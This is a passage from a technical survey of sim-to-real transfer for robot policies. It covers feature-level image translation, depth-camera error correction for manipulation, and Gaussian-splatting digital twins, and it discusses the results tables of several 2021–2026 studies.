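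The real tasks were inserting a peg and meshing a gear, with the part already in the gripper at a slightly random angle and position. Each percentage comes from 40 attempts. The last row shows results for policies trained in TacSL, a simulator that renders the touch sensor's own images.

| Method | GelSight Mini, peg | GelSight Mini, gear | DIGIT, peg | DIGIT, gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the second stage | 92.5% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
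| Translator only, policy unchanged | 85.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Trained on simulated touch images | 77.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Over all 160 attempts per method, the success rates were 92%, 81% and 79%. The translator alone did about as well as a calibrated touch simulation, and the clear improvement came from adapting the policy. Adapting it helped more with the DIGIT, which records less detail than the GelSight Mini. The simulated images might have worked better with more careful calibration, since the team calibrated with a 3D-printed ball that was not perfectly smooth.

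Threading a nut was harder, and Yang and colleagues tried it only in simulation, with a simulated touch sensor in place of a real one. The policy succeeded in 93% of runs when it received the oracle's exact readings, 48% when it received translated ones, and 76% after the second stage. The researchers suspect that random gripping rarely produces the contacts that matter for threading, and suggest having a person guide the robot while it collects the data.

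## Mapping images to the policy's internal features instead of to pixels

The touch translator that Yang and colleagues built for their oracle sensor never produced a picture, because it converted one compressed code into another. The same shortcut works for ordinary cameras. Most neural-network policies already process an image in two stages. An encoder E reduces the image to a list of numbers, called features, and the rest of the policy, the head h, computes the action from them. Engineers can train a second encoder, E′, to output for each camera image the features that E gives for the matching simulated image:

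in simulation: action = h(E(simulated image))

on the robot: action = h(E′(camera image))

The translator E′ replaces E, and h keeps the weights it learned in simulation. E′ has to reproduce only the features E extracts, whereas a pixel translator has to draw the floor and walls even if the policy doesn't use them.

### Cameras that guide a robot to a hidden target

Blumenkamp, Li and colleagues (2022) used this method in *See What the Robot Can't See* for a robot looking for a target outside its line of sight. Six cameras stood around the room and a seventh was mounted on the robot. The cameras had no information about their own positions, but they could exchange messages, so one with a view of the target could help the robot find it.

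The policy has three parts. The encoder turns each fisheye picture into 32 numbers, which the camera sends to the others. A graph neural network, a network designed for data from connected points, combines each camera's features with those it receives. A last network estimates, for every direction u in which the robot could move,

A_u = Q_u − Q

where Q is the remaining distance to the target along the shortest clear path and Q_u is that distance after a move in direction u. The robot picks its direction at random, with a preference for low values of A. The policy learned by imitation in 40,000 simulated layouts, where a path planner supplied the correct values.

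To train E′, the team built eight layouts in a room of 5.7 by 4.2 metres, with cardboard boxes as obstacles. They mapped each one with a motion capture system and copied it into the simulator. Someone then drove the robot around by remote control while the cameras recorded, and the simulator supplied the matching views. Each layout took about 30 minutes to set up and 5 minutes to record. The team kept a fixed camera's images only when the robot was moving within its view, which left 80,000 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing. The loss is

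L = average of ‖E′(y) − E(x)‖²

where y is a real image and x the simulated image of the same moment. This is a reconstruction loss, but E′ reconstructs 32 features instead of a picture. E has to stay fixed, because otherwise the two encoders could reach a loss of zero by giving the same features for every image. The method needs no discriminator, since each real image has one correct answer.

At deployment, every camera ran E′ and sent out the resulting features, and the other two networks ran unchanged. A safeguard outside the policy used distance sensors to push the robot away from nearby obstacles. A run succeeded if the robot reached the target in time without a collision.

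| Layout | Runs | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two obstacles | 29 | 100% | 0.59 |
| B, more obstacles | 19 | 94.7% | 0.63 |
| C, seven obstacles | 21 | 90.5% | 0.50 |
| All | 69 | 95.7% | 0.57 |

The robot arrived in 66 of 69 runs, about the same as the policy's 96% success rate in simulation, but its paths were much less direct. In simulation, which used a larger space, SPL (success rate weighted by path length) was 0.88. Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute the robot's oscillation as it drove to the dynamics gap, which they had not addressed. Errors in the features could also cause oscillation if they changed the preferred direction between frames, as flicker can with a pixel translator. The experiment did not separate the two causes.

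The high success rate is weak evidence for the translator, because a robot can also find the target by wandering. In simulation, a policy whose cameras could not communicate still succeeded in 83% of runs. The team ran no baseline on the real robot, so nobody knows how well the robot would have done with the original encoder. A demonstration with movable cameras is more convincing. The robot could not find the target when it was out of every camera's view, but drove to it once someone moved a camera to bring it into view. The features from real images must therefore have carried useful information about the target through the network.

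### Matching features without image pairs

In *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) let a simulated robot move at random and stored the features of its images. They then let the real robot move at random and trained the encoder against a discriminator, as in a GAN, to make the features of the real images indistinguishable from the stored ones. This avoided the work of rebuilding each real scene.

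A second loss uses two small networks trained in simulation. One predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the other infers the action from two successive sets of features. Training adjusts the encoder to keep both predictions accurate on real images. In principle, this should penalize an encoder that confuses left with right, since actions would then change the features incorrectly. In simulated tests, though, removing this loss made little difference, while removing the discriminator made the policy perform worse than with no adaptation.

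On a real UR-5 arm that had to reach a red disc on a table, adaptation raised success from 15% to about 90% over 20 episodes. Without it, the arm kept moving to the same edge of the table wherever the disc was. Yoneda and colleagues warn that further training does not always improve performance. Because the method uses no rewards on the real robot, an engineer has no direct signal for when to stop.

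### simDP: a fixed action decoder and 50 demonstrations

*simDP* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) splits a diffusion policy into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns camera images and the robot's own state into features. The decoder starts from random noise and uses these features to remove the noise step by step, producing a short sequence of movements. Each movement specifies the gripper's position and orientation and whether it is open or closed. These quantities mean the same in simulation and on the real arm, so the team could reuse the decoder.

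They trained both parts on simulated demonstrations, froze the decoder, and trained a new encoder on 50 real demonstrations per task. No simulated image accompanies the real ones. The new encoder learns from the demonstrator's actions:

L = average of ‖ε − d(E′(y), a_k, k)‖²

Here a_k is the demonstrated action sequence with noise ε added at level k, and d is the frozen decoder, which estimates that noise. The loss falls when E′ produces features that help the decoder recover the demonstrated action, even if they differ from the old encoder's.

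*Encoder-Adapted Sim-to-Real Transfer of Simulation-Trained Diffusion Policies for Robot Manipulation*, the version listed for ICML 2026, describes this as reusing the decoder "with minimal modification". The decoder's weights do not change, but the encoder is also part of the policy, and it trains on real images and real actions. That makes simDP closer to fine-tuning than to zero-shot transfer. The cooperative navigation study also replaced the encoder but used no real actions.

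The table shows the average share of each task's stages that the robot completed over 15 attempts. The comparison policy is a diffusion policy trained only on real demonstrations.

| Task | simDP | Trained on real data only |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking three objects | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Assembling three pieces | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Threading | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Placing a block with a hole over a pole | 0.80 | 0.47 |
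| Average | 0.84 | 0.58 |

These scores are not success rates, since 0.70 could mean that the arm finished the assembly in most attempts or that it usually got most of the way. Jung and colleagues did not keep the results of individual attempts, so they could not calculate margins of error.

With the original encoder, the policy scored 0.00 on both tasks the team tried. The reused decoder helped most when real data were scarce. With ten demonstrations, simDP scored 0.63 on stacking and 0.43 on assembly, while the policy trained only on real data scored 0.13 and 0.07. On assembly, simDP scored higher with ten demonstrations than the real-only policy did with 50.

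However, simDP also scored higher on the real arm than the simulation-trained policy did in its own simulator, averaging 0.82 against 0.60 on stacking and assembly. A translator that only reproduced simulated features would probably not do that. The team attributes the result to the encoder having adapted to demonstrations of the same scenes used in the test, so part of the gain comes from relearning the task on real data. They did not compare simDP with fine-tuning the whole policy on the same 50 demonstrations, so it is unclear whether freezing the decoder helps.

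The method also requires a real set-up that closely matches the simulation. The team matched the objects' sizes and general shapes, the camera's viewpoint and the arm's movement. simDP does not correct any remaining dynamics gap.

### Driving with features learned from flat-coloured drawings

The largest test of feature matching so far is in driving. In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on rasters, which are simple drawings of the camera's view that show roads, lanes, road users and traffic lights in flat colours. Rasters take so little compute to draw that the policy could train for 5 million simulated hours.

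Driving datasets record where the lanes and vehicles are, so a program can draw the matching raster for each camera view without reconstructing the scene. The team froze the driving head and trained a camera encoder to reproduce the raster encoder's features. They started from DINOv3, a general image network trained on over a billion unlabelled images, which already groups the pixels of a car or pedestrian together regardless of lighting.

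With 25 hours of camera views, the policy scored 84.2 out of 100 on one closed-loop benchmark, which was 95% of the raster policy's score on rasters. On a second benchmark, whose simulator supplied none of the training images, it reached 97% of the raster policy's score. With 2.2 hours of views, it scored 80.1 on the first benchmark, compared with 78.4 for the best competing camera-based policy, which learned from 1,800 hours of human driving.

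The team repeated the procedure with a policy that received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, including those of vehicles hidden from the cameras. It drove about as well in simulation, but its camera version kept only 66% and 75% of its scores. As with Yang and colleagues' oracle sensor, the policy depended on information that the real sensor does not record. A policy is therefore easier to translate if it has learned from what the real sensor can also detect.

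Yin and colleagues also added losses that compare the resulting actions and the expected future reward. The feature loss alone scored 84.0, almost the same as all three losses together, and removing it lowered the score by 15.9 points. All the camera images used in training and testing came from computer reconstructions of real drives, and the policy has not yet driven a real car.

### BIFROST learns the features first

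*BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) trains a shared encoder before any policy exists, then freezes it and trains a policy on its features in simulation. An engineer who already has a working policy would have to train a new one to use this method.

The encoder can handle some of the dynamics gap. It processes a history of images and actions, and it learns from 200 recordings of the real robot under remote control. For each segment of a recording, a program puts the simulated robot in the same starting position and replays the same commands. The two robots may then drift apart because their physics differ. The encoder learns to give similar features to histories that lead to similar rewards and similar next features, even if the images and exact movements differ.

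On a real arm that had to push a T-shaped block into place, the policy succeeded in 50% of attempts with BIFROST, 42% with BDA, the two-part method of Truong and colleagues, and 18% with no adaptation. When the arm had to match a pose shown in a picture, the average joint error was 7.6 degrees with BIFROST and 8.2 with BDA. With only three training runs per method, both advantages over BDA could be luck. The evidence from a simulated maze is stronger. With a camera on the robot, BIFROST reached 50% and BDA 34% over ten training runs, but with a view from above the two methods did equally well.

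Grasping is a problem for this kind of pairing. If the real gripper closes on an object and the simulated one slips, the loss still pulls the features of the two outcomes together, which Deng and Hanna call actively harmful.

Other methods move the simulated features towards the real ones, much as sim-to-real translation does with images. *UniLatent* (2026) uses the same squared-error loss as the cooperative navigation study, but freezes the encoder used at deployment and trains the one for the source images. *VLaRL* (2026) passes the simulated features through a learned mapping during policy training, so the robot needs no mapping at deployment.

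### No picture to inspect, and one translator per policy

Mapping camera images directly to features saves time on the robot, because the feature translator replaces the policy's encoder, whereas a pixel translator runs in addition to it. Feature matching can also penalise small but important errors, such as RCAN's artefacts near the gripper, more heavily than a pixel loss does, because an artefact that greatly changes the features raises the feature loss however few pixels it covers.

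But James and colleagues could find those artefacts by looking at the translated images. *CyCADA* (2017) had already listed this as an advantage of adapting pixels. A person can check little by looking at a list of 32 numbers. Engineers can compare the actions that the head computes for a real image and its simulated match, but at deployment they usually have no such match.

A pixel translator can also serve any policy trained on the same simulator's images, whereas features depend on the particular network. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, joined the encoder of one simulated racing agent to the head of another. Even when both had learned the same task with the same green background, the combination scored only 175 points on average, because separate training runs had arranged the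 features differently. Engineers who retrain a policy from scratch therefore have to retrain its feature translator too. They can reuse the image pairs, which do not depend on the policy, so retraining the translator mainly takes computing time. For ARGUS, training the translator took 48 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or the equivalent on several.

There may be a simpler fix. Ricciardi and colleagues fitted a matrix and a constant offset that convert one encoder's features into the other's, and the score rose to 822. The same fix largely failed in a spacecraft-landing game, where the combined agent scored 19, compared with 221 for one trained as a whole. The converted features were very similar to the correct ones on average, but small errors were probably enough to make the spacecraft crash. A low feature loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will work, and engineers still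 have to test it in closed loop.

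## Cleaning real depth images to match simulated ones

Each pixel in a depth image holds the distance from the camera to the surface in that direction. This makes depth images easier to check than the features of a camera image, which can't be checked with an instrument because their correct values depend on the network that will use them. A simulator computes distances exactly, while a real depth camera estimates them with some error. A depth translator has to turn the camera's estimate into the image that a simulator would have produced for the same scene.

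### What depth cameras get wrong

Many depth cameras, including Intel's RealSense D435, compare two infrared images taken from slightly different positions. A near point shifts further between the two images than a distant one, and the camera computes its depth z from that shift:

z = f b / d

Here d is the shift in pixels, f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the two lenses. An error of δ pixels in the shift changes the depth z by about z²δ / (f b), so depth errors grow roughly with the square of the depth. Lidar cameras such as the RealSense L515 instead measure how long light takes to return.

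*Manipulation as in Simulation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors in real depth images into holes, where the camera returns no reading, and value noise, meaning any wrong reading, such as blur, jitter or a constant offset. Stereo cameras often leave holes around the edges of objects, lidar cameras do badly on black or highly reflective surfaces, and both do badly on glass and mirrors. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a shiny surface tends to reflect the light away, which leaves a hole, while glass and translucent plastic bend or scatter it, which gives a wrong distance. Thin objects can also vanish. In one scene from *Manipulation as in Simulation*, the raw depth image merged a metal fork with the plate.

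### Why depth still needs translating

Depth images contain no colours, textures or shadows, so they avoid much of the visual gap between simulated and real images. Liu and colleagues built their simulated scenes from objects of roughly the right shape in front of simple backgrounds, and did not try to match the look of the real room.

The remaining gap can still make a policy fail. *RealD²iff* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of policy on simulated colour images and exact depth. All four picked up a cube in 30 of 30 simulated attempts, but in only 8 to 16 of 30 on a real arm with a D435 camera. After training on simulated depth with realistic errors, all four succeeded in 30 of 30 real attempts, so the failures came mainly from the depth images rather than the colour images.

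Holes, or pixels with no depth reading, seem to do more damage than imprecise readings. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured a real wrist camera and reproduced its errors in a simulated grasping task. At the simulated robot's usual working distance, their measurements implied 0.19 mm of noise and holes in 16.4% of the pixels. For policies trained on depth without holes, twenty times the measured noise changed the success rate by about one percentage point, while holes in 2% of the pixels lowered it by 11 to 28 points, depending on the image encoder. At the camera's measured hole rate, two of the three kinds of policy did clearly worse than policies that had never received depth.

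Rasool and colleagues used a very simple translator that filled each hole with the nearest valid reading and marked it as valid. Policies trained and tested on the filled images regained most of the benefit of depth. However, the holes were small blocks scattered at random, so the nearest reading usually came from the same surface. A real hole can cover a whole microwave door, and filling it requires other evidence of what is there.

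### Imitating each camera's mistakes

Liu and colleagues take that evidence from the colour image. Their camera depth models, which they introduced in a first version of the paper in September 2025, are translators for particular depth cameras:

clean depth = M(colour image, raw depth)

A network can infer shapes from a colour image alone, but a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. The raw depth supplies the scale, and the colour image helps the network find the outlines of objects and fill holes in the depth image. The output is metric depth, meaning actual distances rather than an ordering from near to far.

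Training M requires raw depth images paired with exact ones. Real cameras supply only the raw images and simulators only the exact ones, so the team trained networks to imitate each camera's mistakes and applied them to simulated scenes:

1. They mounted seven depth cameras on one frame and recorded more than 17,000 images with each, in kitchens, offices, markets and other places.
2. For each camera they trained two networks, both of which receive only the colour image. The hole model H predicts the probability that the camera returns nothing at each pixel. The value model V predicts the depth that the camera would report, including its errors.
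3. They ran both networks on more than 280,000 colour images from public collections of simulated scenes, which come with exact depth.
4. A program combined the outputs into an imitation of the camera's raw depth, D̃ = μ(V(I)) × [H(I) < 0.5]. Here I is the colour image, and μ converts V's output to metres with the help of the exact depth. The bracket is 1 where H expects a reading and 0 where it expects a hole.
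5. They trained M to recover the exact depth from I and D̃.

The value model often got the scale wrong on simulated scenes. Training on such data would have taught M to make too little use of the real camera's distances, so the team corrected the scale with a guided filter. In each small window of the image, the filter looks for a factor x and an offset y that minimise

Σ [ (x gᵢ + y − aᵢ)² + εx² ]

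where gᵢ is the value model's depth at pixel i, aᵢ is the exact depth, and ε is a small constant that discourages large factors. The result, x gᵢ + y, keeps the local shape of the camera's errors but has nearly the right distances. Small windows keep it close to the exact depth, and large ones preserve more of the error. The team varied the window size at random and added fine-grained noise by hand, because the networks did not reproduce it.

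M has one encoder for the colour image and another for the raw depth. Each divides its image into patches, and the network combines the information from matching patches before a decoder produces the clean image. Holes go in as they are, without any filling beforehand. The training loss is

L = average of |e| + |∂e/∂x| + |∂e/∂y|

where e is the difference between the output and the correct image, and x and y are now the image's two directions. The last two terms penalise blurred edges, where a small average error can hide a badly wrong outline.

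RCAN's random textures were meant to cover any real appearance, whereas camera depth models imitate the errors of one actual sensor. Colour still matters, because M trains on simulated colour images and then receives real ones. Its encoders start from a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images, which probably helps, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of the colour gap remains.

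### Accuracy in centimetres

The team tested two of the models on Hammer, a public dataset of real images with accurate depth, which they had not used in training. On images from the D435, the average error fell from 5.5 cm in the raw depth to 2.6 cm with the model for that camera. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, fell from 14.6 to 4.0 cm. On images from the L515, the average error fell from 3.1 to 1.6 cm.

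Both models also reduced the error in images from a Lucid Helios, a camera neither had been trained to imitate, from 3.8 cm to 2.5 and 2.7 cm. The paper reports a lower error of 2.1 cm on this camera for PromptDA, an earlier model with the same two inputs. That is probably a copying mistake, since all five of PromptDA's scores on the Helios are identical to its scores on the L515.

The L515 model had an average error of 1.8 cm on D435 images, lower than that of the D435's own model. An engineer who relied only on this test would choose the wrong model for the robot.

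### Bowls, forks and a glass door

For the robot tests, Liu and colleagues trained policies by imitation on 680 to 800 simulated demonstrations per task. The policies received exact depth from one fixed viewpoint, the arm's joint positions and the gripper state, but no colour. To allow for imperfect calibration, they varied the camera's position slightly and randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the images. They added no sensor noise and did no training on the real robot.

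In the kitchen task, a UR5 arm had to pick up a bowl, put it in a microwave and close the door, whose glass appears as a hole in the raw depth. In the canteen task, it had to put a fork in a box, pick up a plate, tip the rubbish off it and put the plate away. The table lists only complete successes. The real tests used ten arrangements of the objects, with three attempts at each. PriorDA is another earlier model that combines a colour image with rough depth.

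| Depth the policy received | Kitchen, D435 | Canteen, D435 | Kitchen, L515 | Canteen, L515 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact depth, in simulation | 30/50 | 21/50 | 32/50 | 20/50 |
| Raw camera depth | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| PromptDA | 0/30 | 1/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| PriorDA | 7/30 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 3/30 |
| Model for the same camera | 26/30 | 14/30 | 18/30 | 22/30 |
| Model for the other camera | 14/30 | 0/30 | 9/30 | 9/30 |

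With raw depth, the arm never completed the first step of either task. It finished 80 of 120 attempts with the model made for the camera in use, compared with 32 of 120 with the model made for the other camera. With the model that had been more accurate on D435 images in the Hammer test, the arm never picked up the plate using that camera. Accuracy averaged over all pixels is evidently a poor measure of accuracy on the few pixels that guide a grasp.

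Liu and colleagues say the policy transferred with little or no loss of performance, and in three of the four columns the real arm did better than the simulated one. They suggest this is because the simulated objects were spread over a wider area and some positions were very difficult. The real test was therefore easier, which could hide some loss.

Better depth also helps when there is no simulator to match. In a smaller experiment, the team trained depth-only policies on 50 real demonstrations per task. Using the D435's model raised success from 3 to 9 of 15 attempts at stacking bowls, and from 0 to 6 of 15 at putting toothpaste in a cup. So part of the benefit in the main experiment may come from giving the policy more information, not only from making real images resemble simulated ones.

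Each image took 0.151 seconds to process on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, or just over six images a second. The small colour translator in VR-Goggles produced about twice as many commands a second on an onboard computer. Six images a second is enough for a slow arm whose policy plans several movements at a time, but could be too slow for catching a ball.

### Adding the errors to the simulator instead

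The raw-depth policies that scored zero were trained on depth images without holes. Engineers more commonly add errors to the simulated depth than clean the real depth. Liu and colleagues call adding errors "a last resort" because it can destroy geometric detail, but they did not test it.

In *PRISM*, Liang and colleagues trained a generator to add realistic holes and wrong distances to simulated depth images. Averaged over three kinds of policy and six real tasks, the success rate was 38.9% for policies trained on exact depth, 53.4% for those trained with simple random errors, and 92.1% for those trained with the generated errors. These policies run on raw depth from the camera, with no extra delay.

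These figures cannot be compared with Liu's, because the tasks differ and the policies also received colour. Neither study by Liang and colleagues compared its policies with cleaning at deployment. *PRISM* also depends on Liu's work, since it learned sensor errors from Liu's recordings and used the released camera depth models to make the matching clean images. Both approaches have to model a particular sensor, but a policy trained on one camera's errors may also need retraining when the camera changes.

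### A target that can be measured

Each real depth image has one correct translation, because the distance to an object is the same in every simulator. The same is true of translating to the simulated contact depth used for robot fingertips. When a translator converts a photograph of a chair into a simulator's style, however, the correct output depends on how someone chose to draw chairs.

A fixed physical target also makes the translator easier to test and reuse. Engineers can measure its errors in centimetres on real scenes, without a policy or a simulated copy of the room. One translator can serve any policy trained on exact depth from a similar viewpoint, whereas VR-Goggles needed a new translator for each building and simDP needed a new encoder for each task. Real images can also supply the training targets. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026)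 computed them for two million real recordings by running a strong stereo-matching network on the cameras' paired images.

### Guessed depth and new cameras

A depth camera can fail to measure a distance even when that distance is well defined. The D435 gave no useful depth reading for the fork, so the model had to estimate its shape from the colour image. The estimate was still inaccurate, but it was better than the raw depth and good enough for the arm to pick up the fork in all 30 attempts. A task that depended on the exact shape of the prongs might have failed.

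The model can also reproduce a large false reading. In one failure, the L515 measured a metal surface as a hole, the colour image contained little information to correct the error, and the model kept the hole. Transparent objects remain difficult for other methods as well. *MIR-Depth* (2026) shows three earlier depth-completion methods blurring the outlines of glassware into the table or filling hollow containers with background depth values. A grasp planner using their output placed the gripper where it would hit the table.

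Each new type of camera needs its own recordings, error models and translator. The project's *Available Camera Depth Models* page offers six translators, including two for different processing modes of the Zed 2i. The D435's translator also gave good-looking results on two cameras with similar technology, but the team had no exact depth to check those results against.

Tan and colleagues trained LingBot-Depth to work with many cameras, using data from several makes of camera and a million simulated examples. To produce realistic holes in the simulated examples, they rendered the two views of a stereo camera and ran an ordinary matching algorithm on them, which failed in much the same places as a real camera's. During training they hid 60% to 90% of the depth patches, starting with those that had missing readings, and the network learned to reconstruct the full depth from the colour image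 and the remaining patches. With this model, a robot hand grasped a transparent storage box in 10 of 20 attempts, whereas it could not grasp the box using raw depth.

*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) improves the model with a better starting network and more data, and reports leading results on 14 depth-completion benchmarks. Nobody has yet tried it on Liu's kitchen and canteen tasks, where the model with the best benchmark results for the D435 did worse than the camera's own model.

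## Keeping a live simulation in step with the real scene

Most of the translators so far use only the latest camera frame, although earlier frames often contain information it lacks. A block that was on the table a moment ago is probably still there, even if the robot's arm now hides it. A running simulation can retain this information. *Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses camera images to correct a simulation of the scene 60 times a second. The policy takes all its input from that simulation and controls a simulated robot. The real robot copies the simulated robot's joint positions.

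A simulation that follows a particular real scene in this way is called a digital twin. It does the same job as a translator, but by estimating where each object is.

### Particles for physics, blobs for appearance

The simulator is Embodied Gaussians, which Abou-Chakra, Rana and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physically Embodied Gaussian Splatting*. It represents each object's shape and mass with particles, which are spheres 4 to 7 mm in radius, and its appearance with Gaussians, which are coloured, partly transparent blobs. Each Gaussian has a fixed position relative to the nearest particle, so the two move together. A typical tabletop scene has about a thousand particles and ten thousand Gaussians.

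The physics program moves each particle according to its velocity and the forces on it. It then shifts the particles so that they don't overlap or sink into the table, and so that those belonging to one object keep their arrangement. The original version could also simulate soft objects such as a rope. Real-is-sim made every object rigid, which raised the speed from 30 to 60 updates a second.

The program draws an image by projecting the Gaussians onto a camera's view and blending their colours from front to back, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It can also calculate how each Gaussian should move to make the image more like a real one.

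Someone has to build this model before the robot starts. In the original system, building it took 20 to 40 seconds and required depth images and an outline of each object. The user also had to state whether each object was rigid. After that, the system needed only ordinary colour images from three cameras.

### How images move the simulated objects

Each update combines a prediction with a correction:

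1. The physics program predicts where the objects are now.
2. The renderer draws the scene from the real cameras' viewpoints, and the program compares the drawings with the camera images.
3. An optimiser shifts the Gaussians slightly to reduce the difference.
4. The program records how far each Gaussian moved and puts it back.
5. It turns those movements into forces on the particles, and the physics program applies them.

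The force on particle i is

f_i = K Σ_j o_j (g_j − g_j⁰)

The sum is over the Gaussians attached to that particle. Gaussian j has opacity o_j, and the optimiser moves it from position g_j⁰ to g_j. K sets the strength of the correction. If the real block is 5 mm to the right of the simulated one, the optimiser moves the block's Gaussians to the right, and the resulting forces push the simulated block to the right too.

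These forces have no counterpart in the real scene. The program uses them instead of moving the block directly so that the physical constraints still prevent a correction from pushing the block through the table or the robot. The optimiser can also change the Gaussians' colours slightly, so that the program does not treat a passing shadow as movement.

K needs careful tuning. If it is too low, the simulated object lags behind the real one, and if it is too high, the simulated object swings back and forth.

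The update needs both physics and image matching. When a real robot pushed a single object, the full method had an average position error of 1.4 cm. With physics alone, the error was 31.7 cm because small errors accumulated. A method that moved Gaussians to match the images, without a physics program, had an error of 6.0 cm even with hand-labelled object outlines, and in one scene it split objects apart.

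The physics can be fairly rough if corrections are frequent. In an article on the method, NVIDIA notes that at 30 updates a second, the simulation only has to stay accurate for about 33 milliseconds at a time. Badly wrong physics still does harm. In simulated tests where a robot picked up objects, the model's physics differed greatly from the test scene's, and the full method had an error of 2.3 cm, compared with 0.9 cm without the physics program.

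### From the policy to the real arm

The real-is-sim policy receives the simulated robot's joint angles and, depending on the experiment, either the block's position and orientation or an image rendered from the simulation. The image is rendered either from the position of a real camera or from a virtual camera on the simulated gripper.

The policy outputs 32 waypoints for the next second of movement. Each contains target joint angles, q′, and an estimate of how much of the task is complete. The commands then pass through the simulated robot:

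policy → targets q′ → simulated robot → joint positions q → real robot

The real robot follows q, the positions that the simulated arm reaches, rather than q′. The simulated arm therefore responds to the policy's commands as it did in training, and the real arm's controller only has to track a path. This removes part of the dynamics gap without the extra policy training that BDA needed. Camera corrections address another part by moving the simulated block to match the real one when the two slide differently.

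The real arm follows the simulated one and always lags slightly behind it. Abou-Chakra and colleagues chose this arrangement mainly because it keeps the software simple. To test a policy in simulation alone, they disconnect the real robot and switch off the corrections. The corrections apply to the objects but not to the simulated arm, so the method depends on the real arm following closely.

### Pushing a T-shaped block

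The team tested the system on one task, PushT, in which a robot arm with a pusher slides a T-shaped block to a marked position. They ran each policy three times from each of 20 starting positions that were not in the training data, for a total of 60 real attempts per policy.

The training data for the main policies was collected with the real robot running. A person steered the simulated robot while the real one followed and camera images corrected the simulation, and the system recorded the simulated states. With 30 such demonstrations, a policy that received the block's position succeeded in about 57% of real attempts. This shows that a policy can control the real robot through the twin, but it does not test training in simulation alone.

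A second policy comes closer to such a test. It learned from 30 demonstrations that a person gave in the simulator with no real robot attached, and its success rate on the real robot was similar. Abou-Chakra and colleagues attribute this largely to the task, which depends mostly on where things are and little on forces or speed. The simulator also modelled the same block and table from real images, so the policy did not face a new scene.

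The team also used simulation to add training data. They ran the first policy in many simulated copies of the scene, found the situations where it got stuck, and recorded 30 simulated demonstrations of how to get out of them. Training on these together with the original 30 raised the real success rate from 57% to 80%. Using 60 real demonstrations gave a similar improvement. With 60 attempts per policy, the margin of error is 10 to 13 percentage points, so the increase is probably real, but smaller differences are hard to interpret.

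The policy with the virtual gripper camera did best, at 82%. When the block was out of that camera's view, the policy moved the arm around until the block came into view. Policies using the twin did about as well as, or better than, one trained on real images, so putting a simulation between the camera and the policy did not obviously reduce performance on this task.

To check how well simulated tests predict real ones, the team saved copies of one policy at different stages of training and tested four of them both in simulation and in the real world. The simulated and real tests ranked the four copies in the same order, although the success rates could differ. Four copies are few, and a random ranking would match one time in 24. The two tests also measured success differently. A real attempt succeeded if the block reached its target, while a simulated one succeeded if the policy's own progress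 estimate exceeded 0.9. The policy learned to make this estimate by training on the time elapsed in each demonstration, so the estimate could be wrong. Checking the block's exact position, which the simulator has, would be more direct.

Even a rough ranking saves time, because later copies were not always better and testing each one on the real robot takes hours. Running 20 simulated scenes at once made testing five to eight times faster.

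### When the simulation loses the object

If the simulated block drifts away from the real one, the policy pushes in the wrong place, and its actions can then prevent the simulation from correcting the error. For example, the simulated pusher may end up between the simulated block and the real block's position. The visual force then pushes the simulated block towards the pusher, but the physics program prevents the two from overlapping, so the block stays where it is. The *Real-is-Sim* project page shows a policy that keeps preventing the simulation from recovering in this way.

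Such failures were more common with the policy trained only on simulated demonstrations. A person giving demonstrations in the simulator can safely pass very close to the block. But the simulated and real scenes never match exactly, so on the real robot the same movement can hit the simulated block and miss the real one. People who gave demonstrations with the real robot attached could see how well the two scenes matched and adapt. They left more room around the block, slowed down when touching it, and kept the arm out of the cameras' view. The policy learned these habits, so the real demonstrations helped the tracking as well as teaching the task.

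Cai, Jansonnie and colleagues (2026), in *GaussTwin*, tested a tracking model based on the one in real-is-sim. They steered a real robot by hand to push objects for 30 to 40 seconds at a time and measured the true positions with a motion capture system. The table gives the average errors in position and rotation.

| Tracking model | Pushing one object | Pushing over a standing block | Pushing two objects |
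|---|---|---|---|
| Based on real-is-sim | 3.5 cm, 18° | 1.0 cm, 5° | 4.1 cm, 19° |
| GaussTwin with object outlines only | 0.6 cm, 5° | 0.9 cm, 5° | 2.1 cm, 15° |
| Full GaussTwin | 0.4 cm, 3° | 0.7 cm, 3° | 0.9 cm, 8° |

An error of 3.5 cm is large for a task that depends on which edge of a block the pusher touches. But nobody in this test was adapting the movements to keep the simulation matched to the real scene, so the test was probably harder than running a real-is-sim policy.

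GaussTwin outlines each object in the camera image and removes the background before comparing images. It also moves all of a rigid object's Gaussians together instead of one by one. Outlining accounts for most of the improvement with a single object, but two objects needed both changes. Outlining takes about 24 milliseconds per update, and the system runs at 25 updates a second instead of 60. Cai and colleagues also restored rope tracking. The rotation of symmetrical objects such as mugs remains difficult to track because they look much the same from several sides.

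### A simulation compared with a translated picture

The twin's main advantage over a translator is consistency. A frame-by-frame translator can flicker, which the shift loss in VR-Goggles reduced but did not rule out. A simulated rigid block cannot change shape or vanish between frames, even when something briefly hides the real one, although tracking becomes unreliable if the cameras lose sight of the real block for long or the robot moves it very quickly.

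The twin can also supply information that a translated image cannot, such as an object's exact pose or the view from a camera that the real setup lacks.

However, someone has to model every object that matters, because a cup that nobody has modelled is absent from the twin. A VR-Goggles translator, by contrast, needed photographs of a new place but no list of its contents. The twin's object models also stay fixed after set-up, so later images can correct an object's position but not errors in its shape or mass.

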